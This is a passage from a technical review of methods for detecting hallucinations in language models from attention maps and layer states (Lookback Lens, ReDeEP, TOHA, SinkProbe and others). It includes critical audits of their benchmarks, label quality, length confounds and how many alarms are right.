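| Layer 28 | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

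In practice nobody marks the suspect passages in advance, so the results for windows matter more. A window counts as hallucinated if any part of it is. On windows, the detector trained on layer states did extremely well on the task it was trained on, but only a little better than guessing on the other task. The lookback-ratio detector's score dropped less between tasks, but still fell to 0.66. Oddly, the layer-state detector scored higher on windows than on marked passages, though windows should be harder. This could be because windows from the same answer appeared in both the training and test data.

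Chuang and colleagues write that the lookback ratios consistently do better on a new task. This is true for windows, but with marked passages the layer 28 classifier did slightly better than the ratios when it moved from summaries to questions.

The coefficients also show that the hypothesis behind the method, that a model hallucinates because it stops attending to the document, fits only some of the heads. More attention to the context goes with correct text for some heads (positive coefficients) and with hallucination for others (negative coefficients). In the test of transfer from question answering to summarization, the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign reached an AUROC of 0.83, close to the 0.85 for all heads. The 100 most positive heads alone reached 0.75, and the 100 most negative alone reached 0.74. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep an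 answer consistent with itself.

A detector's scores can still improve answers even if they don't explain why the model hallucinates. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat repeatedly sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the program kept the one that Lookback Lens rated least likely to be hallucinated. This raised the share of correct summaries on a second news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. A classifier that reads only the text and checks whether the document supports it raised the share to 59.0%. The text classifier was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples and Lookback Lens on only about 1,000, but the comparison shows that a gain of this size is possible without using attention weights.

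### Separate scores for the document and for memory

A low lookback ratio doesn't show what the model used instead of the document, so Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, score the model's use of the document and of its memory separately. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The external context score takes the 10% of document tokens that an attention head attends to most and averages their last-layer vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's last-layer vector. It is high when the model writes something similar in meaning to what the head attends to.

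The parametric knowledge score concerns the feed-forward blocks, which probably store much of what a model remembers from training. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens just before and just after a block and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The detector then combines the scores of selected blocks $F$ and selected heads $H$:

$$\text{risk} = \alpha \sum_{l\in F} P^l - \beta \sum_{(l,h)\in H} E^{l,h},$$

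where $P$ is the parametric knowledge score, $E$ the external context score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers.

On the human-labeled RAGTruth dataset, two versions of the detector reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B, and 0.75 and 0.73 for Llama-3-8B.

The scores measure less than their names suggest. If a feed-forward block helps turn "1931" into "1954" after the heads have fetched the right date, it changes the probabilities and so raises the memory score. If the heads attend to "1931" and the model writes "1931", the external context score may well be high even if the answer is wrong. The method seems better suited to detecting details that are absent from the document than confusion between two items that appear in it.

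Sun and colleagues also tested the selected components by replacing the attention of 32 heads with random weights and multiplying the output of five feed-forward blocks by ten. These changes disturbed the model's predictions of truthful responses more than the same changes to neighbouring components did. So the selected components matter for writing truthful text, but the test didn't measure whether the changes made the model hallucinate.

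Another analysis tested whether the heads attend to the wrong part of the document when Llama-2-7B hallucinates. For each hallucination, the researchers took the part with the most attention and had GPT-4o judge whether it was relevant to the conflict between the document and the answer. GPT-4o judged it relevant in 77.5% of cases. This fits the misses in the letter task, where most models attended to the target and still answered wrongly. But the researchers gave no comparable figure for truthful responses or for randomly chosen parts of the document, so it is hard to know how many parts would have been judged relevant by chance.

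The detector also did much worse when another group tested it. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, ran ReDeEP on two parts of RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B and got AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.52. But they scored questions and news articles separately, whereas Sun and colleagues pooled these with a third task, writing text from data. If hallucination is more common in one task than another, pooling can raise a detector's AUROC just because the detector scores the tasks differently.

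### Links between the answer and the prompt

Bazarova and colleagues proposed a detector, TOHA, which treats an attention head's map as a graph. Each token is a point, and the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. Distances between prompt tokens count as zero. TOHA finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. The head's score is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens.

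Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives an attention weight of 0.7 to a token in the prompt. The second gives 0.6 to the first answer token and at most 0.1 to any prompt token. The shortest links have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is their average, 0.35. If the first token's largest weight on a prompt token were 0.2, its link would have length 0.8 and the score would rise to 0.6.

The second token in this example counts as well connected although it hardly attends to the prompt. That is reasonable if it is the second half of a name the model copied from the document, but misleading if it is an invented detail that follows a copied word. Attention sinks can also make the connection misleading, because a head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the first prompt token connects every answer token to the prompt at a distance of only 0.2.

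Choosing the heads carefully may avoid some of this. TOHA ranks heads by how much their scores differ between hallucinated and grounded answers, then averages the scores of at most ten. The same four heads in Mistral-7B, and the same three in Llama-2-7B, separated hallucinated from grounded answers well on each of three datasets. Bazarova and colleagues call the method training-free, but choosing the heads requires labelled examples, and their experiments used 100.

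TOHA did best on questions about short passages, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on two datasets for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It reached only 0.56 to 0.68 on two datasets of summaries, where a simple uncertainty measure computed from token probabilities matched or beat it on both datasets for Mistral-7B and on one for Llama-2-7B.

Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, let a neural network learn the features from the graph. In their detector, CHARM, each token carries its layer states and the attention it gives to itself, and each link carries the attention weights of all heads. The network updates a token's vector $h_i$ by collecting messages from the tokens it attends to:

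$$h_i \leftarrow \text{update}\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j} \text{message}(h_i, h_j, a_{ij}, r_{ij})\Big).$$

The list $a_{ij}$ contains the attention weights between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $r_{ij}$ marks whether the link runs to the prompt or stays within the answer. After a few rounds, the network scores each token or the whole answer. To save computation, it can ignore links whose weights all fall below a threshold.

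Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate the features of Lookback Lens and LLM-Check to any desired accuracy, for texts of limited length. In the proof for Lookback Lens, the network adds up the attention to the prompt and to the answer separately, then divides. They report that CHARM outperforms these simpler detectors, and that adding layer states may help with hallucinations that don't concern a supplied text.

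The proof covers what the network could compute, not what it learns from a given dataset. CHARM has one clear advantage over detectors that use only summaries of attention, because it keeps each weight together with the content of the attended token. In principle, it could distinguish attention to "1931" from attention to "1954". This flexibility also gives it more ways to learn the quirks of its training data.

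### Eigenvalues and attention sinks

LapEigvals, which Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, comes from the theory of graphs. For each head, it forms a matrix called the Laplacian,

$$L = D - A,$$

where $A$ is the attention map and $D$ is a diagonal matrix. The entry of $D$ for token $i$ is the average weight that the token receives from itself and all later tokens. LapEigvals takes the largest eigenvalues of $L$ for every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression. On six sets of questions and three models of up to 8 billion parameters, it reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.89.

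Binkowski and colleagues chose these eigenvalues because they suspected that hallucinations arise from bottlenecks in the flow of information. Two of them later worked out a simpler reading. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define the sink score of a token as the average attention it receives:

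$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A(u,i),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. (Their formula divides by $T-i$, which is zero for the last token. The version here counts the token itself, as the definition of LapEigvals does.)

A text of three tokens is enough to show the connection. Suppose the attention map is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

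Each row shows how one token divides its attention. The sink scores are the column sums divided by 3, 2 and 1:

$$s_1 = \frac{1+0.6+0.5}{3} = 0.7, \qquad s_2 = \frac{0.4+0.2}{2} = 0.3, \qquad s_3 = \frac{0.3}{1} = 0.3.$$

Placing these on the diagonal of $D$ and subtracting $A$ gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & 0 & 0\\ -0.6 & -0.1 & 0\\ -0.5 & -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are the numbers $\lambda$ for which the determinant of $L - \lambda I$ is zero. Everything above the diagonal is zero, so that determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries,

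$$(-0.3-\lambda)(-0.1-\lambda)(0-\lambda),$$

and the eigenvalues are −0.3, −0.1 and 0. Each one equals the token's sink score minus the attention the token gives to itself: 0.7 − 1, 0.3 − 0.4 and 0.3 − 0.3. The argument works for a text of any length.

The example also shows that the two methods differ, because LapEigvals contains information about sinks but can leave out the strongest one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is $s_1 - 1$, which is negative in practice. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0. If LapEigvals keeps the two largest eigenvalues here, it keeps 0 and −0.1 and drops the first token, although that token is the strongest sink. On long texts, the same will often happen to the opening marker.

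LapEigvals is sensitive to the direction of attention, although Dahlem and colleagues classify it as blind to direction. Transposing the example map and repeating the calculation gives eigenvalues of 0, 0.1 and 0.03, which differ from those of the original. However, the method sorts the values, so its output doesn't show which token each value belongs to.

### SinkProbe

SinkProbe, the detector that Binkowski and colleagues built on this result, sorts the sink scores of all tokens in each head, keeps the $k$ largest and discards the tokens' identities and positions. It combines the kept scores from all heads and layers and fits a logistic regression to them. With ten scores per head, Llama 3.2 3B yields 6,720 features.

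They tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets covering general knowledge, questions about passages, common misconceptions and mathematical word problems. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, except on one mathematical dataset where a program could check them. The researchers removed answers that ran too long or that GPT-4.1 couldn't verify, including about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on HaluEval. They split the remaining answers into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

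SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores from about 0.76 to 0.90. The other methods were also attention-based detectors, including Lookback Lens, LapEigvals and TOHA's features, each with the same kind of classifier. In most of the 23 cases, SinkProbe's lead over the next method was about 0.01 or less, often smaller than the variation between the five parts. On HaluEval with Llama 3.2 3B, for example, SinkProbe scored 0.847 and TOHA's features scored 0.846.

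SinkProbe's results also benefited somewhat from the choice of $k$, because the study tried nine values from 1 to 100 and reported the best for each combination. LapEigvals had the same advantage, but Lookback Lens and TOHA's features had no such setting to adjust. Overall, a very simple feature seems to do about as well as more elaborate ones.

The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt, and is typically the opening marker. From the third-strongest onwards, sinks are increasingly found in the answer. Detection improves clearly as $k$ grows from 2 to 5, which suggests that sinks in the answer carry part of the signal. These sinks are mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and words that belong to the answer's format, rather than words with much meaning. When the researchers trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, it kept only 1% to 4% of the features,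 and the middle and final layers mattered most.

Binkowski and colleagues also argue that the classifier relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors, which would affect the model's computation. For each layer, they plotted how much the classifier uses it and how much the length of head outputs differs between hallucinated and correct answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, both measures peak in the middle layers on two datasets, though some layers don't fit the pattern. This is suggestive, but a head's output depends on every token it attends to, not just the sinks. They call the sink score a correlational signal and leave interventions on sinks to future work.

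These papers also differ in the direction of the lookback ratio. The SinkProbe paper puts attention to the answer in the numerator, while *LEMON* (2026), which aims to monitor models without retraining a detector for each one, describes it as a ratio of attention to the prompt, as in the original. Reversing the ratio leaves a logistic regression's ranking of answers unchanged but flips the sign of every coefficient, so a reader who misses this difference could draw the opposite conclusion about which heads indicate hallucination.

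Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable either. LLM-Check's attention score, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.53 on TriviaQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B in the LapEigvals paper and 0.68 in the SinkProbe paper. The SinkProbe paper used a different judge and sampled the model's answers with less randomness.

### Which errors the detectors catch

The main alternative to reading internal records is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree in meaning. A model that is guessing a year may output 1931 in one sample and 1948 in the next. If it consistently confuses two dates in a passage, however, the samples will agree on the wrong one.

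*The Map of Misbelief* finds a similar split, with attention better at detecting context hallucinations and sampling better at detecting factual ones. Some results for TOHA are consistent with this. On questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset, it scored 0.96 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples, though the comparison used only five samples per question. Attention has an advantage when the evidence is in the prompt because the log then covers the tokens that the model should have used.

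But attention can also help to detect factual hallucinations. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which test general knowledge without a passage, SinkProbe scored between 0.76 and 0.88. Lookback Lens scored between 0.74 and 0.87, which is more surprising because its ratio is supposed to detect neglect of the supplied text, and these prompts contained only the question and instructions. It must have picked up something else, perhaps how closely the model attended to the question, or just the length and format of the answer. Lookback Lens could score highly on questions about a document for the same reason.

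A signal can also change direction. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* reports that more attention to the image is associated with more hallucination on some datasets and less on others. A rule such as "less attention to the image means a higher risk" would therefore rank answers in the wrong order on some of them. The conductance measures of Dahlem and colleagues reversed similarly. A detector therefore needs labelled examples from the setting where people will use it.

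Layer states contain more information than attention weights because they include the content the model is processing. This can help detect factual errors, since the states may reflect how familiar a name is to the model. But a classifier can also learn the topics or phrases that happened to accompany errors in its training data, which may be why the layer 28 classifier lost so much accuracy on windows from a new task.

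Obeso and colleagues (2025) built a detector on layer states that flags invented entities in long answers, instead of giving the whole answer one score. A long description of the library might name the right architect but give the wrong year. With a flag on the year, a reader would know which detail to look up, while a single score would show only that something may be wrong. The detector may draw on the same kind of signal as the features for known and unknown names in Gemma.

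### What a high score means

For the library question, a high score for the answer "1931" is a good reason to reread the passage, but the reader can't tell from the score which kind of misreading produced the error. SinkProbe's features don't record which tokens drew the attention, and Lookback Lens counts attention to either date as attention to the context.

A detector's score isn't the probability of hallucination, even though logistic regression produces a number between 0 and 1. In both the LapEigvals and SinkProbe papers, hallucinated and correct answers get equal total weight in training, however common each is. If such a classifier is otherwise well calibrated, the real odds of hallucination are the odds implied by its score (4 to 1 for a score of 0.8) multiplied by the ratio of hallucinated to correct answers in the data.

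In the SinkProbe data, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 15% of one set of mathematical problems, and Phi-3.5 on 75% of the NQ-Open questions. The real odds for a score of 0.8 would be

$$4\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx 0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\times\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 12,$$

which correspond to probabilities of about 41% and 92%. The ranking of answers within each dataset is the same with or without this correction. A user with time to check 50 answers can therefore start with the 50 highest scores in either case.

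## Audits of the detectors and their benchmarks

A detector can score well on a benchmark by relying on a feature that correlates with hallucination in that dataset, such as answer length or task type. Several groups have therefore retested published detectors with better labels, on new data, or against trivial baselines.

### Labels from word overlap

Before computing an AUROC, researchers have to decide which answers are hallucinated. Many use ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and computes

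$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and $R$ the share of the reference's words. An answer that scores below 0.3 usually counts as hallucinated.

Suppose the reference for the library question is "1954" and the model answers "The new library opened in 1954". Only one of the six words matches, so $P$ is 1/6, $R$ is 1 and the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. The right answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "in 1954", the wrong answer "in 1931" scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

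*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect of such labels. The researchers collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (without the SQuAD passages). They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which compares meanings. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE-L | Mistral on NQ-Open, judge | Llama, average of three datasets, ROUGE-L | Llama, average of three datasets, judge |
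|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Eigenscore (how much layer states vary between sampled answers) | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank (how many independent directions the states fill) | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop for perplexity, is the fall divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, and this is the worst case. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels.

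To check the judge, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L looks worse than it would on ordinary answers. Across all answers, about 73% of those ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations for Llama, and 63% for Mistral, received the same label from the judge. The judge's labels aren't a gold standard, since people rejected about a quarter of its hallucination labels in the sample.

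None of these detectors uses attention weights. The studies of Lookback Lens and SinkProbe mostly used labels from judge models, so the flaw in ROUGE-L doesn't directly affect them, but answer length may.

### Answer length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers tended to be longer than correct ones, even when the judge labeled them. A model that starts with a mistake may then elaborate on it. Some detectors' scores correlate strongly with answer length. For Eigenscore, the correlation was 0.83 with Llama and 0.89 with Mistral.

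The researchers therefore used length as a detector. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Eigenscore had 0.75 and 0.69. Semantic entropy had 0.77 and 0.73, only 0.05 and 0.02 higher than average length.

In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without adding any information, raised the detector's AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.85 to 0.96. Repetition lowers the ROUGE-L score of a long answer, so more of the labels depend on length, which the detector can track.

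A classifier trained on attention logs can also easily learn to use answer length, because features such as the lookback ratio vary with it. This doesn't prove that Lookback Lens relies on length. One could test this by comparing answers of similar length, as Dahlem and colleagues did for their spectral measures, or by training one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the attention features.

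If long answers are wrong more often in practice, a detector that uses length can still be useful, but its success would not be evidence of how the model processed the passage.

### Benchmarks with ready-made false answers

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of these (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) come with prewritten answers, and the study put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. A detector might then succeed by recognising how false answers are worded. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on instruction, and a filter kept the most plausible ones (*HaluEval*, 2023).

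As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares the words of the answers without using the model's internal records. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that a detector with a similar score may not be detecting anything inside the model.

The control's formula defines the score as the similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. This gives only one number for each pair, which can't rank one answer above the other, so the actual program must do something different. If the program compares each answer with the reference, it uses information that no detector has in practice.

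In a second, more convincing experiment, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their own detector, DRIFT, a probe trained on the differences between layer states at four depths in the upper part of the network. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The same doubt applies to other results that depend on the supplied answers, such as TRACE's on HaluEval. It applies less to the SinkProbe study because its models answered the questions themselves.

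On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is an older probe, from 2023, that reads the layer state at the last token. Both probes averaged 0.88 across 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Many of the other methods scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

HaluBench may also contain textual cues. The text-only baseline scores 0.77 on it in the paper's main table, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. Detection was also about as good with 20 training examples as with the full training set, which suggests the probe might be using a fairly coarse cue.

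The sixth dataset is RAGTruth, whose answers rely on supplied documents or data and have human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which is close to guessing. But their table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how layer states vary over ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another. They don't explain the 0.78, which would be by far the best result on this dataset.

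### Whose hallucinations PARALLAX measured

The labels in RAGTruth apply to specific answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, none of which is among the 12 models in PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated, but they obtain the layer states by running a model over a question and a finished answer, and they mention no new human labelling. Llama-3.3-70B was therefore probably run on answers that other models had written. If so, the low scores on RAGTruth are weak evidence about whether a model's own hallucinations can be detected from its states.

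The RAGTruth test was also small. If the test set was one fifth of the 500 examples, as the paper states, it had about 31 answers of one kind and 69 of the other. A detector that guesses at random would score between 0.38 and 0.62 on such a set about 95% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest signal.

The researchers ran all the models with 4-bit weights, a heavily rounded format that saves memory but may distort the internal states. In one case this format produced invalid values, and they had to repeat the extraction with 8 bits. They also wrote their own versions of several published detectors, so a low score may partly reflect the new version. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the other 11 models with four methods on two datasets.

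PARALLAX gives good reasons to distrust some benchmarks, but its most important limit for attention logs is that none of the 22 methods it tests uses attention weights. It doesn't test Lookback Lens, ReDeEP, TOHA or SinkProbe.

### RAGTruth scores and the type of task

The published AUROCs for ReDeEP, which combines attention with changes made by feed-forward blocks, are 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, far above the range in PARALLAX. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that much of this performance comes from pooling three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data.

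In the test data for Llama-2-7B, 82% of the business descriptions contain hallucinations, compared with 35% of the answers to questions and 34% of the summaries. A trivial rule can exploit this by flagging every business description and nothing else. If each task supplies the same number of answers, the rule flags 54% of the hallucinated answers and 12% of the correct ones. For a rule that gives only two scores, the AUROC is

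$$\frac{1 + 0.54 - 0.12}{2} = 0.71.$$

Within any one task, the rule gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The table compares it with three detectors for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
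| Logistic regression on one layer's states | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

ReDeEP's pooled score is higher than its score on any single task and barely above the rule's. This confirms the suspicion raised by Bazarova and colleagues' separate results. The business data come in a distinctive computer format, so detectors could easily identify the task from the model's records. A probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer recognised that format perfectly.

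The simple logistic regression beat ReDeEP on all three tasks. The margin somewhat overstates its advantage, since Dubanowska and colleagues reported results from the layer that worked best. Still, its scores of 0.64 to 0.69 suggest a weak signal remains within each task. This result conflicts with PARALLAX less than it seems to, because the labels here came from Llama-2-7B's own answers.

### Detectors on new datasets

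Dubanowska and colleagues also trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD questions, this time with the passages included. ReDeEP fell to an AUROC of 0.52, SAPLMA to 0.55 and logistic regression to 0.51. Both datasets include questions about short texts, so the change of dataset isn't extreme.

Even ReDeEP's settings depended on the dataset. On Dolly, a smaller set of answers based on documents, it scored 0.62 with Llama-3-8B using settings tuned on that dataset, but 0.50 using the settings from RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the settings from Dolly lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.72.

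Some of the failures may look worse than they are. A detector based on sparse features, trained on RAGTruth's questions and tested on its business descriptions, flagged every answer and scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5000. A ranking would be unlikely to score exactly that, so the program probably computed the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions. A badly placed threshold could then hide a ranking that still worked. The figures for logistic regression show signs of the same problem. SAPLMA also transferred poorly, but its figures don't show these signs.

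DRIFT also transferred badly in PARALLAX. A version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it tended to rank hallucinated answers below correct ones. The best transfer between datasets, from HaluEval to HaluBench, reached 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe this as transfer between benchmarks of the same kind, but elsewhere they class HaluEval as a benchmark with supplied answers and HaluBench as one with freely generated answers.

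Lookback Lens did better in the paper that introduced it, where it stayed above chance on a new task. So some transfer is possible, and Dubanowska and colleagues say their results don't rule out better detectors. But a high score on one dataset is poor evidence that a detector will work on another.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

Detectors may transfer poorly partly because hallucination isn't one kind of event inside a model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factual hallucination. In an associated hallucination, the model draws on a real but misleading connection with the subject, as it might when it answers "Sydney" to a question about the capital of Australia. In an unassociated hallucination, the model knows little about the subject and produces something generic.

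Researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of 12,293 people. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and 8,787 wrong ones. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

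They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers and compared the probes with two signals that don't require internal states. The table gives Llama's AUROCs.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Layer state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Layer states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
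| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

An attention log is therefore a good guide to whether Llama is drawing on what it has learned about a person, but not to whether the answer is true. In the Australian example, the model attends strongly to "Australia" whether it answers Canberra or Sydney.

Part of this contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classified errors by the effect of blocking attention, so a probe on attention should separate the unassociated ones fairly easily. But Wikipedia popularity shows the same gap, and it played no role in the definition. The layer state at the last token retains some information about associated errors, since 0.69 is clearly above chance.

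The problem is worst for familiar subjects. Among the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector tested on obscure ones will miss a larger share of errors in use than in testing.

Sampling several answers doesn't solve this either. A measure of agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly.

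In these experiments, Cheang and colleagues tested two models on four simple relations, without supplying any documents. The same difficulty could arise when a model is given a passage, because copying "1931" from the wrong sentence may involve much the same operations as copying "1954" from the right one, but they didn't test this.

### Detection by another model

When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the model "knows" when it is wrong. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion. A model with special access to its own state should judge itself better than a different model can from the same prompt and output.

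In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. They compared classifiers that used the layer states of the model that wrote the answer with classifiers that used the states of a second model that read the finished text.

Because these first tokens are rare, Gupta and Buscaldi measured performance by PR-AUC, which averages precision (the share of flags that are right) over all levels of recall (the share of hallucinations found). Random guessing gets a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of tokens that start a hallucination.

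For answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best score using its own states at the layers the researchers selected was 0.36. Using the states of Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters, the best score was 0.47. An attention-based detector from earlier research also scored higher with Gemma 2's attention (0.41) than with SmolLM2's own (0.37). Gemma 2 may simply have learned more facts, so the researchers also ran answers by the larger Mistral-7B through SmolLM2.

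| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label-order rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label-order rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The smaller outside model did slightly better overall, with a best score of 0.242 against 0.221, but Mistral's own states did better with two of the five classifiers. The test contained only 57 tokens that began a hallucination, and the researchers trained each classifier once, so results this close could change with another random starting point. In a separate check on SmolLM2, randomly chosen layers worked about as well as those the researchers had selected as most informative. The experiment shows that a model's own states aren't necessary for this level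 of detection, but it doesn't show that outside models are better.

It also weakens the claim of self-knowledge. A large part of the signal must be available from the text, for example because the answer contains a name that the document doesn't mention. PARALLAX may also support this. Its 12 models were probably all given the same HaluBench answers, in which case its probes averaged 0.88 on models that hadn't written the answers.

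*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model has private information about its errors by comparing a probe on the answering model with the best probe on another model and with one that uses only a numerical representation of the text. If the probes on the two models perform equally well, the answering model may still have private information. Two models trained on similar text tend to find the same questions hard, so either one's states can help predict the other's mistakes. The informative cases are those where one model is right and the other is wrong.

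Even a probe that detects errors well may not improve the model's answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe separated correct from wrong reasoning well, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. But sampling several attempts at each problem and keeping the one the probe rated safest worked no better than choosing at random. Asking the model to revise flagged answers lowered accuracy by 3 points. The probe may mainly have separated easy problems from hard ones, which would produce a good overall ranking but wouldn't help to choose between attempts at the same problem.

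### How many alarms are right

Even an accurately measured AUROC isn't enough to work out how many warnings a user should expect or how many will be right. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of correct ones (its specificity), and 5% of answers are hallucinated. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are hallucinated, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 correct answers. Only 40 of the 230 flags, or about 17%, are right.

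In general, if $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $\pi$ the share of hallucinated answers, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

A hallucination rate of 5% isn't unusual. On RAGTruth's questions, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4% of its answers and Llama-2-7B in 52%. The table applies both kinds of rate to the invented detector and to two pairs of measured values from Cheang and colleagues.

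| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right at 5% | Flags that are right at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 80% | 17% | 81% |
| Unassociated errors | 87% | 92.5% | 38% | 93% |
| Associated errors | 60% | 68% | 9% | 67% |

The same detector could seem reliable on an older model and almost useless on a better one. This comparison assumes that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is generous to the detector because a better model may make errors that are harder to detect.

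A detector whose flags are right only 17% of the time can still be useful if checking answers takes little effort. A reviewer who reads the 230 flagged answers finds 40 hallucinations, while one who reads 230 at random finds about 12. But 17% is too low for a program that blocks every flagged answer. If 5% of answers are hallucinations, a detector with 80% sensitivity could flag no more than about 4% of correct answers for half of its flags to be right.

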